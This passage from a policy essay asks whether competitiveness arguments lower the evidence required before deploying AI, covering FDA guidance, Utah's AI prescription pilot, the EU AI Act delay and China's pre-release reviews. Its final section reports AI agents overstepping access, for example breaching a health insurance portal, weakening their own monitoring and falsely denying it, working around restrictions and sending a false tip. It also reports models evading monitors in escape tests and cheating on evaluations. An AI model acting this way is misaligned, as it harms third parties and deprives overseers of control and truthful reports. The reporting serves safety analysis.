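FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that he also cited capital investment. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* lists clarity for developers and predictability for investors as further reasons. It also quotes Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. on "red tape", and none of these reasons involves another country.

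Competition does appear in other health policies. On 19 December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public in a press release how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. It presented the request as advancing President Trump's commitment to American leadership in AI, and also gave lower costs and better care as reasons. The department's AI strategy, published two weeks earlier, is mostly about its internal operations (HHS, 2025).

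Senator Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 and promoted it as a way to win the AI race against China. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the bill would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

| Measure | Main official reasons | Is international competition among them? | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan sandboxes, July 2025 | Winning the AI race, faster adoption | Yes | Would move evidence until after deployment |
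| SANDBOX Act, September 2025 | Winning the AI race, innovation | Yes | Would allow waivers |
| HHS AI strategy, December 2025 | Efficiency, public health | Not a main aim | None directly |
| HHS request on clinical AI, December 2025 | American leadership, cost, better care | Yes, but no rival named | None yet |
| FDA guidance, January 2026 | Innovation, investment, clarity | No | Removed review for some products |
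| Utah pilot, January 2026 | Access, cost, health | No | Moved much of the evidence until after deployment |
| FDA paper on generative AI, August 2026 | Innovation, safety, American leadership | Yes, but no rival named | None yet |

By late 2026, only the FDA's guidance and Utah's pilot had reduced the evidence required before medical AI tools could be deployed. Officials defended both measures without mentioning a rival country.

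The FDA's August paper could even lead to stricter tests. It concerns generative AI, such as language models. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market yet uses this technology in a regulated way. In the announcement by FDA (2026), Acting Commissioner Kyle Diamantas said that the United States "must lead" in shaping how AI is developed and used safely. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to judge such devices by their competency, much as medical boards judge doctors. A device would first take written tests and then have to show its competency in clinical use. How much evidence it needed would depend partly on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper is not guidance and does not settle whether the FDA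 has the legal power to do all this.

The agency received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could cede American leadership in medical AI. It used the competitiveness argument mainly to ask for clearer rules, with worked examples and requirements that rise gradually with risk. It also wanted each device tested on the tasks it will perform rather than on general competence, which is close to what Khlaaf and West want for military AI.

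Europe's experience suggests that strict regulation does not always mean falling behind. In 2025 a language-model tool for doctors called Prof. Valmed received the European mark that allows its sale as a moderate-risk medical device. By then American doctors were using similar tools that no regulator had checked.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has a sandbox in which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company for one to three years. In January 2026, the state announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* lists the aims as helping patients keep taking their medicine, preventing avoidable hospital visits and reducing spending.

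Utah's AI prescription renewal program covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients, and it automatically passes some cases to a person. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

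Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start using AI because a doctor has already chosen the drug, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment may come to harm. But a patient's condition can change between renewals, and an AI without the full medical record may miss a change such as worsening kidney function. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to make access to that record a condition of the pilot. It compared the AI with ordinary renewals, which is fairer than comparing it with a fully informed doctor.

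Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, doctors would disagree with about 65 of the AI's renewals per 1,000 requests. Some of these renewals may be dangerous, while in others the doctor may just have wanted a blood test first. The doctors worked with Doctronic, which gave them a reason to judge the AI generously, although the state has begun an independent review. Utah could learn more by sending the same requests to two outside doctors and comparing their disagreements with the AI to their disagreements with each other.

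The agreement rate also does not measure progress toward the state's announced aims. To find out whether patients take their medicine more reliably or go to hospital less, Utah needs a comparison group, which it could create by lottery, as New York could in its school pilots. A review of 250 patients also cannot rule out rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate of such renewals could still be about 1.2%.

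Utah expanded the programme before those questions had answers. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Choosing a drug is harder than renewing a prescription, though acne is a mild condition to start with. The state also brought in outside evaluators for the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which corrects one of the main faults of the first results.

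### What happens to evidence promised for later

Sandboxes depend on companies producing evidence after deployment. The FDA has long experience with promises to do this, because it has two ways to give patients access to a product based on weaker evidence than usual.

The first is emergency use authorisation. Once the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies it, the FDA may authorise a product that it reasonably believes may be effective. The likely benefits must outweigh the risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. Makers must then report harms and often have to continue their studies, and the FDA can revoke the authorisation at any time.

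During the Covid-19 pandemic, the results of the FDA's emergency authorisations depended on how much evidence it required first. For vaccines, it required large randomised trials with about two months of follow-up. Pfizer's trial had roughly 44,000 participants, and the company met the standard for full approval eight months after the authorisation. But once the vaccines were available, companies offered them to the people who had received a placebo, and most accepted, which ended the long-term comparison early. In March 2020, the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid patients on little evidence. It was able to revoke the authorisation just 11 weeks later because researchers in Britain were already running a large trial, which found no benefit.

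The FDA was most lenient with antibody tests, which show whether someone has been infected before. In March 2020 it let companies sell them without authorisation if they had checked the tests themselves. Many unreliable tests reached the market, and in May the agency began requiring companies to apply for authorisation. Two senior FDA officials later wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy had been flawed. The March policy is the closest precedent for the January 2026 guidance, because in both cases the company vouches for its own product. The thyroid program is less urgent than a pandemic test, so there is less excuse for skipping an outside check.

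The second way is accelerated approval, introduced in 1992 for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can sell the drug after a trial shows an effect on an indirect measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit. Many patients with HIV or cancer got effective drugs years earlier because of this programme.

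Confirmatory trials have a mixed record. The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that companies had not finished the trials for 104 of 278 accelerated approvals. Many of the 104 were recent, but 35 had a trial past its original deadline, in a few cases by more than five years. In 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases. The FDA had given full approval to 29 of the 46, so it sometimes accepted another indirect measure as confirmation. Companies had withdrawn ten approvals, and seven were still undecided.

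Withdrawing a product after bad trial results can also take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial published in 2019 found that it did not work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while its makers contested the withdrawal. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and made withdrawal easier.

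| Permission | Evidence needed first | Duty afterwards | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency use authorisation | Reason to believe the product may work | Report harms, often continue studies | FDA revokes it, or the emergency declaration ends |
| Accelerated approval | Trial showing an effect on an indirect measure | Confirmatory trial | FDA withdraws it, or grants full approval |
| Utah sandbox | Safety plan agreed with the state | Report results to the state | Expires after one to three years |
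| FDA's 2026 enforcement discretion | None submitted to the FDA | Apparently none | FDA changes its policy |

Utah's sandbox has an expiry date, which accelerated approval lacks, so a company cannot keep operating just by prolonging a dispute, as Makena's makers did. Congress's 2022 reform suggests a further condition, that a company should enrol the first patients in its comparison study before it deploys widely. Under the SANDBOX Act, waivers could last ten years, almost as long as Makena was on sale, so the expiry date would put little pressure on anyone.

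### Patients who wait and tools that fail

Slow adoption of a good medical tool leads to avoidable deaths. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that misdiagnosis kills about 371,000 Americans a year and permanently disables another 424,000. They extrapolated from a limited number of studies, but even a tenth of their estimate would be large. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects that the United States could also be short of up to 86,000 doctors by 2036.

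Some AI tools have helped patients in trials. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues tested a program in Taiwan that reads heart traces and alerts doctors to patients at high risk of dying. They randomly assigned 39 doctors to receive the alerts or not. Among almost 16,000 patients, 3.6% of those whose doctors received alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it amounts to seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

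In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. Between screenings, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer, compared with 1.76 in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance.

There is less evidence on language models that advise clinicians. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied one over nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians with access to the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but the study did not detect an increase in how many patients felt better.

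Other tools did well where their makers built or first tested them but worse elsewhere. In an Italian trial in 2020, doctors who used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 55% of patients, against 40% without it. When Uri Ladabaum and colleagues introduced a similar program at Stanford, the rate was 40%, compared with 42% before. Withdrawing such a tool may also do harm. At four Polish centres, the rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28% to 22% after doctors had got used to working with it. The study wasn't randomised, but its result fits the finding that some students do worse when they lose access to a chatbot.

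The United States adopted AI-like software for breast screening before good evidence existed. The FDA approved computer-aided detection in 1998, Medicare began to pay extra for it, and by 2008 clinics used it on about three-quarters of mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues found that it had not made radiologists more accurate, although it cost more than $400 million a year. The software in the Swedish trial does the same job much better, and doctors have reason to believe this because the trial compared it with ordinary screening first.

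The best-known failure is the medical records company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that more than half of American hospitals used the model, and that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. They use this case to criticise the FDA's clearance process, but Epic sold the model without clearance. The case is better evidence of the risk of leaving software outside review, and the January 2026 guidance leaves more software unreviewed.

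A hospital can check for this kind of failure without delaying patients' access for long. Researchers at the University of Michigan found the sepsis model's faults by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of about 38,000 past hospital stays. An American hospital could likewise run the Taiwanese program on last year's heart traces and see within weeks whether it identifies the patients who died. If it does, the hospital could randomly assign doctors to receive the alerts or not, as in Taiwan, so that half the patients benefit from the start. If the program works as well as it did in Taiwan, about 35 patients who might have lived with it would die for every 5,000 in the comparison group. The hospital should stop the comparison as soon as the result is clear. It may not need one at all if several trials elsewhere and its own records already agree.

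## Whether the framing is what lowers the bar

Hegseth invoked war when he relaxed testing rules for military AI, while the FDA relaxed its rules on some medical software without mentioning a rival. Officials may have had other motives in both cases. In January 2025 President Trump told agencies to find ten regulations to repeal for every new one, whatever the subject, and in April he ordered the repeal of a limit on water flow from some shower heads, a rule unrelated to international competition. A government this hostile to regulation might have cut rules on AI even if China had no AI industry.

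### Other explanations

At least five other explanations compete with the effect of framing, and each would leave different signs.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were right |
|---|---|
| Competitiveness framing | Officials ask for less evidence where they see a rival, and keep their standards elsewhere |
| General dislike of regulation | The same officials cut rules just as readily where there is no rival |
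| Lobbying | The change follows contact with companies and matches what they wanted |
| Budget cuts | Evaluators lose staff while the rules stay the same |
| User demand | The bar falls first for products that people already use |
| Honest belief that the tool works | Officials cite results, and still want tests of tools with poor results |

In the earlier model of a deployment decision, framing raises *R*, the value of being early, and belief in the tool raises *p*, the chance that it works. An official who dislikes regulation will assign a high value to *c*, the cost of the test. Demand from users also raises *R*, because people lose something while they wait, but that loss has nothing to do with a foreign country. Any of these changes can lead an official to skip a test, so the decision alone does not reveal the reason for it.

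The explanations can also work together. A company that wants to avoid a test to save money may argue that the test would help China, because that sounds better than complaining about the cost. If officials would have refused a request based on cost, the framing lowered the bar, even if the company never believed it. Whether the company was sincere therefore matters less than whether officials would have kept the requirement without the argument.

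### The order that Trump postponed

The best-documented case is the review of frontier models before release. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, officials worried about its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The White House drafted an order under which developers could give the government their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft as about as modest as such an order could be. Participation was voluntary, and one clause ruled out using the order to create compulsory licensing.

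Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled about three hours before, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Here the decision-maker himself applied the competitiveness argument directly to pre-deployment evidence.

But lobbying and a dislike of regulation could also explain the episode. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all called Trump shortly before he cancelled. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later government could easily make it compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source whose explanation was that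 Trump "just hates regulation".

Twelve days later Trump signed a version that gives the government at most 30 days for review. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that some in the industry had expected a longer period. The shorter period fits a worry about speed. If the American lead is about three months, the low end of recent estimates, a 90-day wait before release would use up nearly all of it, and a 30-day wait would use up about a third.

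The worry is weaker than this sum suggests, because a company can train its next model while the government tests the last one. A company that thought it would lose the lead by waiting could also have refused to take part. Sacks's fear of a compulsory scheme is mainly an objection to regulation, and it would apply equally without competition from China.

Lobbying does not fully explain Trump's decision to drop the voluntary review either, because the industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the review, while the heads of xAI and Meta called Trump before he dropped it. He may have sided with them because he already agreed with them.

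### How companies promoted the race

Companies have spent heavily to promote the race argument. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Transformer also describes advertisements about the race by the Meta-funded American Edge Project. A political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

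By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 proposals for the Action Plan, and in every one of them, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data. OpenAI may sincerely believe that copyright law helps Chinese developers, but it is suspicious that rivalry with China supports everything the company asked for.

Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese model developers, wants tighter controls. Their business interests predict these positions better than their shared belief in the rivalry does. Transformer has an interest too, since its main funder is a foundation that is concerned about catastrophic risk and has supported some of the think tanks behind the Biden administration's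 export controls.

Companies evidently expect the argument to work, but it has sometimes failed. As Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned in 2025 that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from its bill. California's governor did veto SB 1047, a bill on safety tests for powerful models, but his main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people would use them in risky settings.

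The fullest study of how lawmakers responded is Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which covers six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three recurring ideas in the testimony: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies' work on it serves the nation's interests and values. She calls the third "AI nationalism". By her count, 10 of 16 witnesses came from the technology industry, though elsewhere she gives the total as 21. Several senators repeated the industry's ideas, sometimes dropping the qualifications.

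Only AI nationalism involves other countries, and the speakers did not all invoke China in the same way. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects faked media, warned against adopting "regulations that China has put in place". Gupta saw strict regulation as the Chinese approach, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that America must deregulate because China has fewer rules.

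The other two ideas can lower the bar even without a rival country. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, thought a pause in AI development would not happen because companies were in a "gold rush". Leach's study is good evidence of who used these arguments and which senators took them up, but it can't show what the senators would have done without them. To estimate that, a researcher would need similar hearings in which nobody mentioned China.

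### What experiments have found

Survey experiments can separate the effect of framing from the other explanations. Researchers mention China to a randomly chosen group of people and compare their answers with everyone else's. No published experiment appears to have used this method to ask how much testing an AI system should have before use, though several have asked related questions.

In 2018, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, randomly assigned Americans to read different short news articles. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that an article arguing that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China barely changed support for military AI or for cooperation with China, which could include common safety standards. Another article, which warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, reduced agreement with more military investment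 by 27%.

Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had first read that an AI arms race was beginning. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of additional race framing, so it doesn't show that race framing has little effect. Race framing could have a larger effect on people who had seen none.

Experiments on weapons have found clearer effects. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, people became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons after learning that other countries were already developing them. But the effect appeared whether those countries were allies or rivals, so people may have been responding to the news that such weapons are becoming normal. Competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit military AI.

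In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 39% of Americans supported developing AI weapons, and 53% did so if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). An earlier Brookings survey found a similar rise, from 30% to 45%, but Brookings asked its questions one after the other, which may have encouraged people to change their answers. People who want the army to build a weapon may also still want it to test the weapon for years.

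Mentioning a hostile state may not be enough to change opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support for autonomous weapons did not depend significantly on whether the enemy was an aggressive state or a terrorist group.

The only large experiment with lawmakers measured their attention. In late 2021 Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, some about technological competition and others about the ethics of AI, and recorded who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that emails with a story raised engagement by 34%, and emails with expert information by 28%, compared with emails that only described the organisation sending them. Stories about growing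 competition with China did no better than stories about ethical harm, such as a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true of both parties. Clicks don't show how legislators would vote, and those who opened a link about China may still support testing.

Members of Congress may respond more to economic arguments. *Is technology governance changing?* compared public messages about AI with those of federal policymakers between 2017 and 2020. Public discussion seemed to influence what policymakers talked about only when the discussion concerned the economy. This evidence is based on timing, without random assignment, so some other event may have prompted both groups' messages.

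The closest evidence that rivalry makes people give up protection comes from China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded some internet users of AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share their data. Privacy is a different safeguard from testing, but people may reason the same way about both.

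American polls suggest that most voters would not accept weaker rules in return for a lead in AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 79% thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to promote American competitiveness, so the result does not simply reflect the sponsor's preferences.

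The Gallup question about rules did not mention China. When Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* included China in the choice in April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations, which have their own reasons to want AI regulated. Outside the United States, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to judge made-up regulations whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation whatever the AI was for.

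If the framing lowers the bar, it probably does so by influencing officials or giving them a justification for lowering it, since most voters seem unmoved. Researchers could test part of this with an inexpensive survey asking 600 hospital managers how long a trial they would want before buying a diagnostic program. A third would read only a description of the program, a third would also read that Chinese hospitals already use it, and the rest would read the same about Canadian hospitals. If the two countries had the same effect, the managers would be following other hospitals, and rivalry would have little influence.

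### Europe's delayed duties

The European Union is a useful check on the American cases because its government and history of regulation are different. Its AI Act of 2024 lists "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applicants and controlling critical infrastructure. Vendors of systems for these uses have to manage risks, document how the systems work, and show that they are accurate and that people can oversee them. Most vendors of stand-alone systems check their own compliance.

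Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology, partly because of heavy and inconsistent regulation. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until officials better understood their drawbacks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws.

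White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* give most of the dates that followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | European Parliament approves the Omnibus on AI |
| 8 July 2026 | EU institutions sign it |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force, three days after publication |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on certain uses of AI take effect |
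| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |

The delay is law, so the high-risk duties do not yet apply. National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause in regulation. The new bans, including one on apps that produce fake nude images, make the Act stricter in one respect.

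The Omnibus mainly changed when evidence is due, but the delay may also reduce how much evidence vendors ever produce. Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its maker changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception. The sixteen-month delay gives private employers, for example, more time to buy hiring software that may never have to meet those duties.

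Politicians clearly used competitiveness to justify the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points to their talk of "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". But there were also practical reasons. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, so companies could not easily prepare for inspections. Many governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act.

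The Commission first proposed that the duties start soon after it confirmed the standards were ready, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. That design fits the practical explanation well. Parliament and the national governments replaced it with fixed dates. Companies can plan around these, but the delay will stay in place even if the standards are ready early. If politicians postpone the duties again after the standards are finished, the practical explanation will look much weaker.

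European officials have also used competitiveness to defend strict rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as a way to address risks and give Europe a leading role globally. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and argues that it only bought time. Two years of warnings about falling behind delayed the deadlines but left most of the Act's requirements in place.

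### China's reviews before release

China's case suggests that fear of a rival is not enough to lower the bar. The Lowy Institute's *Real AI gap between China and the West isn't chips or models* quotes China's 2017 national plan on the need to strengthen "comprehensive national power, and national competitiveness", yet the government has added requirements since then.

Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to file details of them with China's internet regulator within ten working days of launch. Many chatbots must also pass a security assessment before release, for which a 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse. Much of this concerns political content, but the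 numbers are more definite than anything in Hegseth's January memo.

Medical software goes through a separate review in China. The country's medical regulator puts new kinds of AI that help doctors reach a diagnosis in its highest risk class, so makers need its approval before selling them. Some of the AI tools in Chinese hospitals therefore had to pass a test, which weakens the argument that Americans should skip testing to keep up with those hospitals.

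The Chinese government lowered the bar in one respect. Its April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment of every generative AI service offered to the public. The final rules, published that July, required one only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. They also exempted AI that companies and research institutes develop or use without offering it to the public. Competition with the United States probably contributed to these changes, but complaints from Chinese companies and a weak economy may have too. The government kept the checks that protect its political control, which it evidently valued more than deploying AI a few months sooner.

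### Schools, defence and health compared

The table compares the evidence that American schools, armed forces and medical regulators ask for in late 2026.

| Part of the bar | Schools | Defence | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show it | The vendor, if a district or a funding rule asks | Project teams, who report progress every month | The maker, though only to doctors for some software |
| What kind of evidence | Studies of pupils, where the federal tiers apply | Mainly demonstrations, usage and effects on missions | Usually accuracy on past scans or records |
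| How much | One good study can be enough | The January memo sets no maximum error rate | Rarely a trial that measures patients' health |
| When | New York and Los Angeles paused most use before reviewing it | Vendors should deliver new models within 30 days of release | Before sale for scan readers, largely during use in Utah |
| Who judges | Mostly the local district | Department officials, beside a smaller independent test office | The FDA, or each doctor for exempt software |

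In 2025 and 2026, the evidence required before AI is deployed fell in defence and for some medical software, but rose in the two largest school districts. The lack of a foreign rival in primary schools does not by itself explain the rise there, because medicine has hardly any foreign rival either and the FDA still removed review for some products. Officials have other reasons to require less evidence, and those remain when there is no rival.

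Evidence requirements held up better when they were set by statute. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive operational testing that Congress requires, and a company that sells software for reading X-rays still needs FDA clearance. European politicians took about eight months to turn the proposed delay into law, even though it had wide support, whereas Trump abandoned a voluntary review in a morning. Legislatures can also lower the requirements, as Congress did in 2016 when it exempted some medical software, but they have to do it in public and with a majority.

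Independent evaluators gave limited protection against lower evidence requirements. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office even though Congress had created it by law, and the Education Department's research arm lost most of its staff. South Korea's auditors reported only after the government had spent the money on AI textbooks. An evaluator can help maintain the requirements only if it has enough staff and reports before the decision.

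Local control allowed New York and Los Angeles to restrict chatbots while the President was urging schools to use more AI. It also allowed Utah to let an AI renew prescriptions. Local control makes policies more varied, which helps anyone comparing them, but it does not reliably raise or lower the amount of evidence required before deployment.

Visible harm has been more effective. Parents can see a child copying answers from a chatbot, and their protests led New York to drop its permissive guidelines. But a patient whose sepsis goes undetected may just seem unlucky, and the public may never hear about the failure of a secret military program. Mythos made a danger visible before it had caused a disaster. An administration that had repealed Biden's reporting requirements then created its own review. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by O'Brien, said the administration had "belatedly discovered"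 the need for something it had dismantled.

In these cases, the best predictor of a change in the evidence required is whether one official or agency could change the rule without anyone else's consent. Hegseth could waive department policy, the FDA could decline to enforce device rules, and Utah's AI office could relax state requirements. Los Angeles administrators had similar discretion and used it to require more evidence. Competitiveness arguments are therefore likely to matter most where only one official or agency has to be persuaded.

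### How strong the evidence is

None of the cases provides strong evidence that the competitiveness argument lowered the bar. Strong evidence would show that an official asked for less evidence before deployment because of a rival, and that lobbying, dislike of regulation or some practical problem would not have led to the same decision. Evidence is partial when officials used the argument and the change fits it, but another explanation fits about as well.

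| Case | Evidence that framing made the difference | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon memo, January 2026 | Partial | Hegseth tied faster fielding to a race, but had already cut test staff without mentioning China |
| Review of frontier models, May–June 2026 | Partial | Trump cited China, but lobbying and his dislike of regulation also fit |
| EU delay, 2026 | Partial | Calls for competitiveness came first, but the technical standards were late |
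| China's softer final rules, 2023 | Weak | Industry complaints and a weak economy also fit, and many checks remained |
| US order on AI in schools, 2025 | Weak | Trump cited global leadership but left the evidence rules alone |
| South Korea's textbooks, 2023–2025 | Weak | The ministry gave mainly domestic reasons |
| FDA guidance and Utah's pilot, 2026 | Weak | Officials did not cite a rival |

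The Pentagon memo comes closest to strong evidence. Hegseth cited the race as his reason for speed in the same document that set the 30-day target and created the board to waive rules. His department also faces real adversaries, and the experiments on weapons suggest that people respond to foreign competition in this field. A weak grade means only that there is little evidence of an effect. FDA officials may have had China in mind without saying so, and the grade could change if their private messages became public.

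A large change in the American lead would be a better test. If the United States moved two years ahead of China, officials who had cut testing because of the race should be willing to restore some of it. Those who had cut it only because they dislike regulation would probably find another reason not to restore it.

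## More capable and autonomous AI systems

AI agents increasingly act without a person checking each decision first. A doctor reads a diagnostic program's suggestion before treating a patient, and an officer looks at a vehicle marked by a targeting program before firing. But a company might give an agent access to its servers and email on Friday evening and ask it to clear a backlog of software faults by Monday. Nobody would read every step, since that could take as long as doing the work.

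### Long tasks without supervision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before companies release them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. A chatbot that invents a refund policy misleads the customers who ask about it, but an agent that can pay refunds may send thousands of wrong payments overnight. If many companies use the same model, the same fault can appear in all of them at once.

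Some of this harm is permanent. The shop can ask for its money back, but it can't make a customer database private again after the agent has posted it online.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, though the prime minister called the direct effects minor. In two more cases, described in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one then falsely denied it.

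In October, Anthropic made similar disclosures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, another version of Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police treated it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

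None of these cases did much damage, and they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because agents also complete many tasks without trouble and companies can disclose only the failures they have found. The delays in discovering the failures are more worrying. Deploying first and testing later makes sense when people notice failures quickly, but in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases the authorities learned of the problem only months later.

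### Why tests reveal less

Developers often monitor an agent by having a second AI model read its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked how well this works for the models that AISI tests before release. It found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

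AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The researchers had asked for the escape, so the experiment measured ability. It doesn't show how often a model would try to escape unprompted, but a monitor has to work whenever one does.

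Test scores are also harder to interpret because models sometimes cheat. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating attempts and treats its count as a lower bound. In one case, testers accidentally set a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no harm. A good score from undetected cheating makes a model look more skilled than it is and hides its tendency to break rules.

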